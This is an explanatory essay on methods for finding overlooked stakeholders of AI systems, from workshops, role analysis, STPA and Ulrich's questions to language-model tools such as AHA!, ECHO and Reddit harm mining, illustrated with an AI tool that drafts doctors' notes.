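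The researchers first interviewed 27 people who work in such groups and drew four goals from what they said. The assistant should help with everyday tasks, recognise informal groups, counter misinformation about them, and work for people with different languages and levels of digital skill. In a design session guided by Design Justice, participants then described typical users and proposed features. The researchers built a prototype and interviewed seven practitioners about it.

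The work changed the design. A standard assistant for charities might have required a registration number, which would have shut out many of these groups. The final interviews led to further suggestions, including other ways to recognise informal groups, warning people more carefully about false claims before they encounter them, and keeping volunteers involved in the assistant's work. But seven interviews about a prototype can't show whether the assistant would reduce harm in regular use.

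The project also followed some principles more closely than others. Mokhberi and colleagues applied Design Justice after they had set the four goals, and their research question already assumed that the groups would use AI. The people they interviewed run charities and don't represent everyone the assistant could affect. Families in Iran who receive the aid appear in the groups' shared records and could be badly hurt if the assistant exposed those records. In Value Sensitive Design they would be indirect stakeholders, whom a project led by its users can miss.

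*AI for Abolition?* (2025) describes a related project with practitioners of restorative justice, which focuses on repairing harm instead of punishing the person who caused it. The practitioners helped design a framework for evaluating language models for their own work. This gave them modest but useful control, because the people who design an evaluation decide which failures it counts.

People can also change a system without an invitation from its designers. Facebook used an algorithm to flag suspected fake names. Costanza-Chock says that the algorithm's training data overrepresented European names, so it wrongly flagged Native American users, and that Facebook also suspended the accounts of drag queens who used their stage names. After a campaign in which several prominent drag queens began moving to a competitor, Facebook changed its process for disputing a flag and offered more gender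 options. It also claimed to have corrected the bias against non-European names, but when Costanza-Chock was writing, no one outside the company had studied whether it had. The new gender options changed only what other people saw. The campaigners had gained some influence over Facebook's policy but no control over its internal records, which still classified every user as male or female.

### Can it work for a general-purpose model?

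The charities in the AMINA project are a fairly clear community. A general-purpose language model, by contrast, has users in many countries and also affects people who have never used it. A developer can't invite all of them to a design session, and any small group it invited would have a weak claim to speak for the rest.

Costanza-Chock doubts that anyone can design for all people, and would ask instead which people a design serves best. For a general-purpose model, the practical response is probably to consider each use separately. A developer could ask speakers of African American English to help write the tests for a toxicity filter, and ask disabled people to help judge how an image generator depicts them. *Resistance Technologies* (2025) describes Design Justice as a way to evaluate whether a design reduces or reproduces inequality, not as a single prescribed method, so this approach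 seems consistent with it. But it leaves out any community the developer doesn't think of and any use nobody has foreseen.

Communities can have more influence over a local application, such as the hospital's interpreting software, than over the model it is built on. The hospital's patients could decide when staff may use the software and what happens to the recordings, but not what data the model was trained on or when its developer replaces it.

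*Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems* (Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues, 2021) describes Apple's similar power over app developers. Some iPhone apps had been using the identifiers of connected devices to locate people without permission. In 2017 Apple blocked access to the identifiers, which protected users' privacy but also stopped some legitimate network apps from working. The developers of those apps could not preserve both privacy and function, however carefully they had consulted their users.

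A community that designs an application on somebody else's model takes the same risk. If an update made the hospital's software worse at a rare dialect, the patients who speak it could persuade the hospital to stop using the software, but they couldn't make the developer repair the model. They would have that power only if the developer agreed to it in a contract or a law required it.

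## How can a team find stakeholders it did not expect?

A team can look for overlooked stakeholders by sorting people into roles, telling stories about the future, tracing where data and money go, working back from possible losses, or asking outsiders for names. These methods draw on different sources of ideas, so they miss different people.

For example, a company might be building an AI tool for family doctors. A phone on the desk records the consultation, software transcribes it, and a language model drafts the notes. The doctor corrects and signs the draft, which then becomes part of the patient's medical record.

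Unaided, the company's team might list doctors, who want to spend less time typing; patients, who want privacy and accurate notes; clinic managers, who pay for the tool; and the clinic's IT staff. That list would lead to sensible precautions, such as asking patients' permission before recording. But everyone on it is either in the room or involved in buying and running the tool. (This is an invented example, so the people whom each method adds to the list are illustrations, not findings about real clinics.)

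### Sorting people by role

The simplest method is the direct and indirect stakeholder analysis of Value Sensitive Design. *Stakeholder Analysis*, a short guide for designers, breaks it into four steps:

1. Choose the technology and the setting.
2. List the individuals, groups, organisations, institutions and societies that it might reasonably affect.
3. Separate those who interact with it from those it affects indirectly.
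4. Write down the possible benefits, harms and tensions for each.

Friedman and colleagues suggest making a first version at a desk, then correcting it by talking to people.

At step 3, the team would notice that its "indirect" column is almost empty. It could add the typists who used to type doctors' dictated letters, patients in the waiting room, who may be seen sooner, and relatives whose illnesses come up when a doctor asks a patient about family history.

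*Identify Indirect Stakeholders* (Teeters, 2022) offers a 60-minute group exercise that helps with step 2. Participants trace a product's effects from one person to the next. A course for teachers, for instance, affects their students, who may tell their parents about it. In one of Teeters's examples, a team planning a health programme for children under five in areas with little fresh food realised that teenagers in the same families would hear the advice too. The teenagers had different problems with weight, so the team adjusted the programme's message to support them. With the notes tool, the chain might run from the doctor to an elderly patient, then to the daughter who looks after him and relies on the printed summary.

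Switching roles can also help a team find stakeholders. In a study of an app that lets parents monitor teenagers, participants first answered as a parent who uses the app, then as a parent whose child has a friend with the app on his phone. A doctor on the notes team could imagine a friend telling his own doctor about her drinking while the tool records. She would see that the tool collects information about people who aren't there and never gave permission.

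Friedman and colleagues mention a project in which the analysis drew attention to bus drivers, who turned out to be key indirect stakeholders of an app for passengers. But an empty column shows a team that people are missing without showing who they are, so the team still has to identify them from its own experience. Friedman and colleagues list identifying indirect stakeholders among the areas where their approach particularly needs new methods.

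### Stakeholder Tokens

Stakeholder Tokens is a method that uses role play to find people a team has left out. The organisers make a first list of stakeholders and invite members of a few groups, choosing prominent groups if they want depth and neglected ones if they want breadth. Participants write labels for everyone they think is involved, and the organisers ask who else would care and whether anyone is missing. The participants then stick the labels on small figures, such as wooden peg dolls, and stand them on a large sheet of paper. They draw lines to show how the people are connected, and may act out a short scene. Ten to twenty figures are usually enough.

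Suppose the company invites a clinic receptionist. She draws a line from the doctor's notes to the letters she posts to patients, because the letters quote the notes. A team of engineers might not have known about the letters. When the group acts out the arrival of a letter, someone has to play the person who opens it, who could be a violent husband reading what his wife told the doctor about him.

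The method's developer tried it in 2016 with 27 people in Washington state. The subject was medical aid in dying, in which a doctor prescribes a lethal drug to a terminally ill patient who asks for it. Fifteen participants came from medical institutions and 12 were volunteers with charities, and all had counselled patients at the end of life. Each listed between 8 and 17 stakeholders. Their 341 labels fell into 21 broad categories, including easily forgotten ones such as morticians and medical examiners.

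This exercise demonstrated the method but didn't test whether the tokens helped, because nobody made a list without them. People who work with the dying might have thought of morticians even if they had only pen and paper. A fair test would give a second group the same prompts and time, but no tokens.

The trial also shows the method's main weakness, which is that the participants come from a list somebody has already made. Patients, their families and opponents of aid in dying did not take part. The participants also tended to put core stakeholders in the middle of the paper and peripheral ones near the edge. A team that reads the drawing as a ranking could conclude that the violent husband's wife matters less than the IT department.

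### Cards and stories about the future

A team usually pictures its product on launch day, being used by the intended customer. *Envisioning Cards* are meant to get the team to consider other times, scales and uses. The current deck (Friedman, Nathan and colleagues, 2024) is free to download and has 42 cards in five suits: stakeholders, time, values, pervasiveness and "multi-lifespan", for problems that outlast a human life. Each card has a title and picture on one side and a short activity on the other. A practitioners' guide to the cards suggests either drawing a card at random, doing its activity and then drawing another, or choosing the most relevant cards and keeping them on display during the project.

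For the notes tool, three kinds of change might each add somebody:

- **Time.** A child's record contains a remark her mother made about her behaviour when she was six. At 25 she applies for a job that requires a medical check.
- **Scale.** Nearly every clinic adopts the tool. Trainee doctors no longer learn to write notes, and a patient whose accent the software handles badly can't find a clinic without it.
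- **Misuse.** Managers use the recordings to rate doctors. The doctors, whom the team had listed as users, become decision subjects.

A *value scenario* develops one such change into a story. Friedman and colleagues recommend that it cover indirect stakeholders, widespread and long-term use, and effects on both society and the user. Before the study of parental monitoring, the researchers wrote roughly 20 scenarios. In one, a father secretly installs an app that lets him read his son's messages and switch on the phone's microphone. He also learns a lot about his son's best friend, and wonders whether he is spying on that boy too and should tell his parents. Anyone who reads the story will think of the friend and his parents, even though none of them has the app.

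A scenario for the notes tool could be short. Dana tells her doctor that she sleeps badly because her brother Leo drinks, and the tool puts Leo's name in the notes. Two years later, in a custody dispute, her husband's lawyer obtains her medical record. The court decides that Leo, who looks after the children every weekend, may no longer be alone with them. From this scenario, the team can see that Leo and the children are stakeholders, and that leaving his name out of the notes might have prevented the harm.

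Affected people can write scenarios as well. Researchers asked homeless young people to write about how a mobile phone could keep someone like them safe. One wrote about recording police harassment. Another thought a phone might not help, because someone who calls the police about a crime "might get beat up later for snitching". A designer who has never been homeless could easily assume that a quick way to call the police would make the phone's user safer.

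Stories are limited by what their writers know, and a vivid one can make an unlikely harm seem common. Published evidence on the cards mostly describes how people use them. TH Köln's *Design Methodology*, an account of a university class, reports lively debates and says participants felt the cards had helped their confidence, but that doesn't necessarily mean they found more stakeholders. In 2022 Müller and colleagues wrote that it was largely unknown how effective the cards and Stakeholder Tokens were under real-world conditions.

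### Ulrich's questions about absent people

The social scientist Werner Ulrich developed *critical systems heuristics* in the 1980s to help people examine where they draw the boundary around a problem. It consists of twelve questions, three each about motivation, power, knowledge and legitimacy. A team answers each question twice, first for how things are and then for how they ought to be. According to *Critical Systems Heuristics* (Ulrich and Reynolds, 2010), the first nine questions concern the people involved in a plan, and the last three concern people who are affected by it but not involved.

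The table applies six of them to the notes tool.

| Question | How things are | How they ought to be |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits? | Doctors and the clinic | Patients as well |
| What counts as success? | Minutes saved per consultation | Also whether patients still tell the doctor what matters |
| Who can change that measure? | The company and the clinic | Patients have a say |
| Who counts as an expert? | Engineers and doctors | Also interpreters, and patients who have found errors in their records |
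| Who speaks for those affected but not involved? | Nobody | A patients' advocate, and someone for people with dementia |
| What chance do they have to reject the plan's assumptions? | They can refuse the recording | They can refuse without a longer wait or worse care |

When the two answers differ, the team can discuss why. Here, asking about success adds patients who keep quiet about depression or drug use because of the microphone. A measure of minutes saved would count their silence as a benefit, because a patient who says less has a shorter consultation.

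The question about absent people is the most useful for building a stakeholder list. *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (Ulrich, 2022) extends it to future generations and the natural world, which can never speak for themselves. But a team has to think of a group, such as people with dementia, before it can appoint a spokesperson for them, so the question is better for finding representatives than for finding new groups.

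The wording can also be an obstacle. A reader who had studied the questions for a master's project told Ulrich that her interviewees liked the idea but found the language wordy and inaccessible. Ulrich replied that most people manage well with a shorter version once they have understood the longer one.

A company can also answer all twelve questions and change nothing. Ulrich does not claim that the questions lead to the right boundary, and he leaves that choice to democratic decision-making. Systems Thinking Alliance's *critical systems heuristics* notes that the method's success often depends on a public debate strong enough to overcome existing power. A private software company has no such debate unless it brings in outsiders.

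Researchers have used the questions in several real projects. Reynolds used them to evaluate three rural planning projects in Botswana. He and Ulrich also took part in a study in Guyana, where land-use projects affect the Makushi people without directly involving them. *Critical Requirements Engineering in Practice* (2019) describes using the questions while gathering requirements for Homesound, a system to safeguard elderly people who live alone. These case studies don't show whether another method would have found the same people. *Towards Ethics-Driven Requirements Engineering* (2025), which proposes the questions for self-driving cars, reports a lack of empirical studies.

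### Tracing data, labour, money and decisions

A team can rely less on imagination by tracing one thing that moves through the system, such as data, from the point where it enters. At each handover, the team asks who supplies the data, who receives it and who could stop the transfer. Contracts, invoices and database access lists help because they record handovers that nobody on the team remembers.

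| Flow | Path through the notes tool | People it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Voices become a recording, a transcript, notes and perhaps training data | A friend who came along to the appointment |
| Labour | Workers label recordings to improve the software, and staff correct bad drafts | Contractors who listen to distressing consultations, and nurses who fix notes after hours |
| Money | The clinic pays a subscription and bills insurers on the basis of the notes | Patients who pay more because longer notes support a higher charge |
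| Decisions | Other people rely on the signed notes | A woman who loses a disability benefit because the notes left out her pain |

The people in the last row can be far from the clinic. The official who decides on the benefit may never have heard of the tool and would have no reason to suspect that software wrote the notes.

Tracing data, money and decisions can find only the people they reach. Someone who hears about the recordings and stops going to the doctor produces no data, pays the clinic no fee and appears in no decision. Tracing can also stop at a supplier that won't disclose its contractors.

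### Asking each person for more names

In *snowball interviews*, each person the team interviews suggests others. The team starts with a few people in different positions and asks what happens when the notes are wrong and who has to deal with it. It then asks for the names of other affected people, preferably including someone who would disagree. It interviews those people and repeats the process, recording who named whom.

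A doctor might name a nurse, who names a sign language interpreter. The interpreter explains that she speaks for deaf patients in the first person. If a patient signs that his chest hurts, she says "my chest hurts", and the tool picks up only her voice. When she asks the doctor to repeat a question, the tool may attribute her confusion to the patient. She then names a deaf patient who has already had trouble with errors in his record. The team had listed neither of them, and the problem is specific enough for an engineer to fix.

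But people mostly name people they know. If every chain starts with clinic staff, it may never lead outside the clinic. It is unlikely to reach a former patient who left because of the recordings, or a migrant without legal papers who is afraid to give her name at reception.

A team can spot this problem by checking its record of who named whom. If twenty names all trace back to two doctors, the team has explored only one circle of acquaintances. It should start new chains elsewhere, for instance with a patients' group, an interpreting agency, a homeless shelter or whoever handles complaints.

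### Working back from losses

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, or STPA, is a method from safety engineering that analysts use for complex systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants. It treats accidents as failures to keep a system under control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, suggest starting with three tasks:

1. Identify the stakeholders.
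2. Have them say what they value.
3. Turn each value into a loss to prevent.

The analysts then identify *hazards*, which are conditions that could lead to a loss, and draw a diagram of who controls what. They look for actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances and finally work out why somebody might take them.

In the notes example, a patient values her health, so one loss is injury from the wrong treatment. A hazard is a signed note with the wrong dose. The unsafe action is a doctor signing a draft she hasn't read. She might do this because she has seen thirty patients that day and the tool's drafts have been right for weeks.

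The team then asks who acts on the note, and adds the pharmacist who dispenses the drug and the home carer who gives it to the patient. Either might catch the error. But if the pharmacist notices it and phones the clinic, the clinic may correct that one prescription without telling the company, and the tool will keep making the same mistake. The diagram would show that no information travels from the pharmacist to the people who can fix the software.

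The first task is the weak point. The handbook's examples of stakeholders are users, producers, customers and operators. A team that copied those headings would list doctors, its own company and the clinic, and might even leave out the patient. The method allows a longer list, since the handbook accepts any loss that any stakeholder finds unacceptable. It also tells analysts to document the losses they exclude, which would at least let an outsider see who is missing.

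In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA for AI and tried it on three systems: one that predicts serious infections in premature babies, one that adjusts insulin doses, and one that generates images for storyboards. Their analysis counted social harms among the losses and covered how people collect data, build the model and use it, as well as the model itself.

The losses the researchers listed seem to reflect whom they talked to. For the infection warning, Rismani met the developer and a data scientist and relied mainly on a published paper. The four losses listed are injury to the babies, wasted time, damage to the doctor's reputation and loss of patient privacy. The list leaves out the parents, who would have to live through a false alarm or a missed infection. For the image generator, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people, including artists,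 and the list includes losses of creativity, diversity and accessibility. Broader consultation is the obvious explanation for the difference, but three cases can't prove it, because the systems differ too. Even the image generator's list does not explicitly mention the artists whose work might be in the training data.

Practitioners in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) liked that STPA begins with stakeholders, values and losses, but found it hard to decide where a system ends and how to draw a diagram for something like ecological harm. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls STPA labour-intensive and notes that it needs experts. For the insulin system, Rismani met two researchers every month for eight months.

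### What outsiders added to a map of a welfare system

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing these methods. It examines Avola, software used by a Dutch city that applies the legal rules on welfare benefits and advises caseworkers on who is eligible. The city describes Avola in its public register of algorithms. Eight people took part in the study, six of whom joined the mapping workshops: two city employees, two people from the offices of municipal ombudsmen, who mediate between residents and the city, and two from civil-society organisations.

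The researchers first mapped the system using the register and other public documents. Participants then spent 40 minutes marking what was missing from the map, guided by a worksheet of 11 questions, and another 40 minutes comparing notes. The groups made quite different additions.

| Group | What it added or questioned |
|---|---|
| City employees | The politicians who commission the system and approve or reject it |
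| Civil-society staff | Complaint routes through the courts, the data protection authority and the ombudsman, and the question of who had taken part in the city's risk assessments |
| Ombudsman staff | Youth support organisations and counsellors, and the question of whether residents know which data the city uses |

De Troya and colleagues then used the maps in an STPA of their own. They say the participants helped them identify hazards they could not have seen from the register alone. For instance, an ombudsman employee pointed out that a resident's data might be out of date. A caseworker who trusts the software because it "simply" applies the law might then refuse the resident a benefit they are entitled to.

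This is useful evidence that outsiders notice different things from the insiders STPA teams usually consult, but it is weaker evidence that the mapping itself helped. A public register is a short summary, so almost any informed person could add to it, and there was no comparison group that simply talked for three hours. Some of the analysis also drew on an internal assessment shared by city employees. When that assessment asked about measuring errors, the city answered that they were too marginal to quantify.

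The method suited some participants better than others. The ombudsman staff added the least to the map, and one of them called it "a completely different way of thinking" from their own work, which starts with the person rather than the system. A team that judged participants by how many boxes they drew would have undervalued the ombudsman staff, who work most closely with residents who have complaints.

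No benefit claimants took part. The researchers chose organisations that already act on residents' behalf and have the expertise to challenge the city. That choice makes sense for finding gaps in complaint procedures, but a claimant might have raised problems that never reach an ombudsman, such as people giving up on their applications. In the notes example, a complaints officer could explain how patients get errors corrected, but might know nothing about patients who never ask to see their notes.

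### A workable order

Friedman and colleagues set no fixed order for the methods of Value Sensitive Design, and no trial has compared different sequences, so the order below is a judgement. It starts with the methods that take the least time and money, and places each one at the last point when the team can still easily act on its likely findings.

| Stage | Method | What it could still change in the notes tool |
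|---|---|---|
| Before the decision to build | Ulrich's questions, answered with some outsiders, alongside those of Design Justice | Whether to record consultations at all |
| First outline | Role analysis, then tracing | Which data the tool keeps, who can see it and who labels it |
| Before the team fixes the requirements | Snowball interviews and Stakeholder Tokens | How the tool handles interpreters, and which parts of the notes go into letters |
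| Early prototype | Envisioning Cards and value scenarios | Whether notes name relatives, and whether managers may use recordings to rate doctors |
| Detailed design | The rest of STPA | Checks before a doctor signs, and a way for pharmacists to report errors |

Role analysis and tracing come before the interviews because they give the team people to start with. The team should then revise the role analysis based on the interviews. It should list the losses for STPA as soon as it has a first set of stakeholders, even though the full analysis has to wait for a detailed design. Some practitioners in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* wanted to examine unsafe actions earlier than teams usually do, while the results could still shape requirements.

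A small company that lacks the resources for all of this could do the role analysis and tracing in an afternoon, then interview a few people from outside the clinic. It would probably learn more from those interviews than from a second afternoon with the cards, because an interpreter knows things about consultations that engineers won't come up with by brainstorming. Full STPA is easier to justify for a tool like this one, where a mistake can injure somebody, than for software that edits meeting minutes.

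Finding a stakeholder late is still useful, but the available remedies are worse. A team that learns about the interpreter before it writes the requirements can design the tool to tell three voices apart. After release, the team may have to tell clinics to switch the tool off for deaf patients, and those patients' doctors would then be the only ones who still have to type.

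## Can software find the people a team misses?

Software can add people to a team's list in three ways. A language model can list possible stakeholders and harms from a description of the system. A search tool can find reports of harm from similar systems. Software can also identify from public complaints who was harmed and how.

All three are much faster than interviewing people, but they can still miss the same groups. A language model learns from what people have written, so it may leave out groups that people rarely write about. But it has learned from far more text than any five engineers have read, so it may list groups that none of them would recall.

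### Filling in a grid

Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, describe an early generator built around the language model GPT-3. For a hiring system, it works like this:

1. A practitioner writes a short description of the system and what it decides.
2. The stakeholders become the rows of a grid. GPT-3 can draft this list from an example for another system.
3. Types of failure become the columns. The system can wrongly accept or wrongly reject someone, and can do so once or repeatedly. The scenario may or may not call the error egregious, and may or may not name a kind of harm, such as financial strain. Those four choices produce 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 columns.
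4. A template turns each cell into a short scenario. For example, you are an applicant, the system has wrongly found you unqualified, and you may be harmed because...
5. GPT-3 and crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, complete the sentence.
6. The practitioner reviews the answers.

The grid makes people consider combinations they might otherwise skip. The harm to a wrongly rejected applicant is obvious, but it takes more thought to notice the hiring manager whose reputation suffers because the system keeps approving unqualified people.

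The researchers tried AHA! on five imaginary systems and collected 4,113 answers from GPT-3 and 98 crowd workers. About 7% of the answers were unusable, mostly because they made no sense in context. Crowd workers wrote nearly two-thirds of the unusable ones, even though the researchers had already rejected and replaced around 40% of the crowd's responses.

The table shows how many different kinds of harm each source produced per stakeholder, on average.

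| System | Crowd workers | GPT-3 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning staff emails for toxic language | 13.7 | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| Moderating social media posts | 13.9 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
| Diagnosing disease | 8.2 | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| Hiring | 11.1 | 10.9 | 13.6 |
| Approving loans | 9.0 | 10.3 | 13.7 |

The last column exaggerates the benefit of using both sources. It includes every answer from each, so it can't contain fewer kinds of harm than either one alone. A fairer test would compare it with an equally large set of answers from GPT-3 only. The two sources emphasised different things, which is better evidence for combining them. GPT-3 produced more examples of lost opportunities, poor service and damage to well-being, while the crowd wrote more about stereotyping and about legal and reputational harm.

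### What nine practitioners noticed

Buçinca and colleagues also interviewed nine people with experience or expertise in responsible AI, seven from one large technology company and two from universities. Each person first brainstormed a system's harms unaided, then browsed AHA!'s answers for the same system. All nine pointed to sensible harms that they thought they would have missed.

Some of those harms affected people they had overlooked. One practitioner looking at the social media system said, "I would not have thought about content moderators", and added that they should have, because the job is so stressful. An academic looking at the hiring system said other applicants were "very easily forgotten about" and that people probably overlooked an applicant's family and friends too.

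But the other applicants and the family and friends came from the hiring list, which the researchers wrote by hand to show GPT-3 what a stakeholder list should look like. The content moderators are a better example of what software can add, because GPT-3 drafted the list that includes them, although the researchers then refined it.

The interviews are good evidence that a prepared list can remind experienced people of groups they have left out, but weaker evidence that a team needs a language model to write the list. The interviewees had only part of a 50-minute session to brainstorm, and a team with a whole afternoon might have remembered the moderators.

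### What ChatGPT left out every time

In *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks*, Ofsa and Topcu (2025) gave ChatGPT-3.5 a NASA design challenge for a mission that would take four people to the dwarf planet Ceres, and asked it to list the stakeholders. They did this in 25 separate conversations and compared each answer with their own list of 12.

On average, ChatGPT found 6.76 of the 12 stakeholders on the researchers' list. Another 4.8 entries were too specific for such an early stage, such as a particular NASA laboratory, and 0.2 were wrong. ChatGPT's lists therefore covered only a little over half of the researchers' stakeholders, but a team that judged them by length would have thought they were nearly complete, because they averaged 11.8 entries.

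The prompt said that a stakeholder could be "a human, organization, engineered system, or environmental factor". Even so, ChatGPT never listed the environment in which the crew would have to survive, or conditions on Earth that could affect the launch. Ofsa and Topcu report that it always left out external systems too. (They also say that it "often" overlooked communications networks and launch infrastructure, so the result is clearest for the environment.)

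Repeating the prompt would fix some omissions but not others. ChatGPT listed the crew in roughly half of the 25 conversations. If the conversations are independent, a team that combined ten would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the crew. But combining all 25 would not have added the environment, because none of them listed it.

Ofsa and Topcu suggest that ChatGPT was repeating a habit of human engineers, who often leave non-human things off their lists. That plausibly explains why it left out the environment, but not why it left out the crew, whom few human planners would forget. The word "stakeholder" could also be part of the problem, since it usually means a person or organisation, and ChatGPT may have followed that meaning despite the instruction. Asking what could affect the mission, or what the mission could damage, might have produced a different list.

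ChatGPT-3.5 is far weaker than today's models, so its score is weak evidence of how many stakeholders they would find. But a team can easily check whether a current model has a similar blind spot by running the same prompt several times and noting which kinds of stakeholder never appear.

### The example shapes the list

The example a model is given also affects which stakeholders it lists. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) gave GPT-4 a list of stakeholders for a system that approves bank loans, then asked for the stakeholders of a hiring system. About eight of the 13 groups GPT-4 listed were adapted from the loan example. The bank became the company, other banks became other companies, and the loan applicant's family became the job applicant's family.

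The other groups included regulators, the remaining human resources staff, and labour unions. These were useful additions that took a few seconds to produce, and a team of engineers could easily have missed the unions. But if the loan example had omitted families, the hiring list might have omitted them too. When a team writes the example, the model may therefore leave out the same groups the team overlooked.

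To keep their survey manageable, Tantalaki and colleagues then narrowed the 13 groups to four: applicants, marginalised groups of applicants, the developer and the hiring company. That is reasonable for an experiment, but in a real assessment the same cut would have removed families, unions and existing staff after the software had found them.

### Imagined applicants and simulated patients

ECHO is mainly a method for linking harms to their causes. The researchers wrote scenarios about hiring and medical diagnosis, each with one of five kinds of bias, such as training data that underrepresents part of the population. After a one-hour lecture on AI bias and harm, 251 students read two scenarios each and chose up to two harms per question from a fixed list. GPT-4 answered the same questions.

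The answers were mostly sensible. For applicants, the most common choice was usually lost opportunity, and for patients it was worse health. Only about 16 people judged each scenario, so the evidence that different biases lead to different harms was thin. Of the eight combinations of system and stakeholder, only the one for groups of patients showed a clear difference (p = 0.001). Four others fell just short of significance (p between 0.07 and 0.10).

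The students may have applied for jobs or been patients, but the researchers didn't recruit them for that experience. Some students chose "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios that contained no violence. The options also excluded harms to society as a whole. Because the researchers combined GPT-4's answers with the students', the results don't show whether GPT-4 identified anything the students missed.

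In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) used software instead of people to identify stakeholders and risks. The language model GPT-4o named up to nine stakeholder groups for each of three systems. For a program that decides whether patients need surgery, these included surgeons, nurses, patients and family members. The researchers then described the system from each group's position, for instance as something surgeons use or that affects family members, and had a second tool list the risks.

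The researchers paraphrased each description in six ways so that the results would not depend on one wording. They counted a risk for a group only if it appeared for every paraphrase that produced any risks. They recorded a conflict when at least one group had a risk and another did not.

| System | Risks | Risks in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 30 | 20 |
| Autonomous vehicle | 25 | 14 |
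| Medical diagnosis | 47 | 10 |

Part of this apparent conflict could come from the wording. Suppose the tool lists "data bias" for all six descriptions of the surgeons but only five of the six for the nurses. Under the strict rule, the surgeons see data bias as a risk and the nurses don't, which counts as a conflict even though no surgeon or nurse has disagreed about anything.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that simulated stakeholders may not capture the complexity of real situations. The simulation could still help a team prepare questions for real nurses, but it can't show what nurses think. A team that records it as consultation has listed nurses as stakeholders without consulting them.

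For the AI tool for doctors' notes, a language model might well list sign language interpreters as stakeholders, and a capable one might suggest that the software could attribute a patient's words to the interpreter. But the team would still need a real interpreter to say how often that happens and whether a proposed fix would work. She could also object to the recording, which a simulated interpreter has no standing to do.

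### Finding reports that practitioners will take seriously

A tool called Farsight takes the second approach, searching for what has already gone wrong and showing practitioners news reports about systems related to their own. A team building a face-matching component might see a report about Robert Williams's arrest, for instance, and realise that its list should include everyone whose photo is in the database.

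A real case is harder to dismiss than a generated one because it has already happened. But a search can find only what someone has reported, so it misses the slow and hidden harms that rarely reach the news. The results also depend on how the team describes its system. If the team writes only that the software compares two photos, the closest reports may be about unlocking phones.

Practitioners can also ignore the reports. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed meetings at a technology organisation that was trying to introduce responsible AI (RAI) practices. The organisation had templates, training and a governance team, but many data scientists saw the work as paperwork. One team completed its assessment forms afterwards, just to show clients that it had complied. The researchers argue that people who build less dramatic systems have seen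 so many headlines about biased hiring and policing that they assume the problem doesn't concern them.

Their answer is *sticky stories*, short stories that a set of language model programs writes about the practitioner's own kind of system. The stories are designed to be concrete, severe, surprising, diverse and relevant. In one, software schedules lift repairs according to how often people use each lift. David is the only employee who uses the accessible lift, so the software keeps delaying its repairs, and the lift eventually breaks down and traps him for hours. David never uses the maintenance software, and a team that listed only building managers and repair crews would miss him.

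Nahar and colleagues compared sticky stories with ones that a language model wrote from a simple prompt. Evaluators rated 99% of the sticky stories as severe, compared with 68% of the others, and 78% as surprising, compared with 35%. In a study of 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special interest in responsible AI, those who read sticky stories spent ten times as long identifying harms. They also identified five times as many new categories of harm.

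This is encouraging for teams that would otherwise treat the assessment as a formality. But the results are counts of kinds of harm, not groups of people, and more time spent on a task doesn't guarantee a better assessment. Because the researchers designed the stories to be severe and surprising, a team also shouldn't use them to judge how serious or likely a harm is.

### Half a million complaints on Reddit

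The third approach starts with what people say has happened to them. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model picked out about 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI or distress about it. For each post, it recorded who was harmed and who was using the AI, then wrote a summary. It extracted short phrases from the summaries, merged similar ones, and sorted the most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. Running the models cost about $3,500.

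Many of the people in the posts hadn't chosen to use AI. Delivery drivers complain about algorithms that set their pay, and job applicants about automated interviews that make no allowance for disabilities. Patients object to medical staff entering their details into AI tools without permission. One author describes a junior colleague who pasted more than 200 customers' records into a chatbot. Those customers may never have found out, so they probably wouldn't have complained themselves.

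More than 70% of the posts concern harm to the author, but the author isn't always a user of the AI. A driver who writes about her own pay, for example, is a decision subject. The data are also least reliable about who is using the AI. In small checks, the model identified that person or organisation correctly in only 8 of 12 posts, compared with 13 of 14 for the harmed party.

The first filter was deliberately broad. When two researchers checked 50 of the posts it had selected, only 70% were about AI harm. If that rate holds for the whole collection, roughly 170,000 of the 575,000 posts aren't about AI harm. Nearly half of the posts fall under user frustration, much of it about routine problems such as subscription fees.

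Rowe and colleagues compared their categories with an expert taxonomy of AI risks from MIT. The Reddit categories fully covered 13 of its 24 topics, partly covered 8 and missed 3: environmental harm, the concentration of power, and the welfare of AI systems. Some posts mentioned these three topics, but too few to form separate categories. The posts also described harms that the MIT taxonomy doesn't describe separately, such as grief when a company withdraws an AI companion. Posts about this grief rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced a popular model, and again in February 2026, when it retired that model.

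This method can miss people like the neighbours of the Southaven turbines. The researchers chose forums where a high share of posts were about AI harm, and excluded posts that didn't explicitly mention an AI tool. They would not have counted a mother who complained on a local forum about a droning noise at night, or a patient who didn't know that software influenced his insurer's decision. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and Rowe and colleagues did not systematically test the model on other languages.

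A team could run the same process on its own support tickets or on a forum for people its system affects. This would help most with groups who know software is involved and have somewhere to complain.

### Who reads 800 harms?

AHA! produced an average of about 820 answers per system. At 30 seconds each, one person would need nearly seven hours just to read them. One of the nine interviewees warned that the real work could become filtering the list for harms a team can act on.

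Much of that reading would be repetitive. The researchers sorted all 4,113 answers into just over 50 kinds of harm, so each kind appeared about 80 times on average. Some of the repetition is useful, since a damaged reputation means something different for one doctor than for the whole medical profession. But a tired reviewer could easily skip the one answer that mentions a new group.

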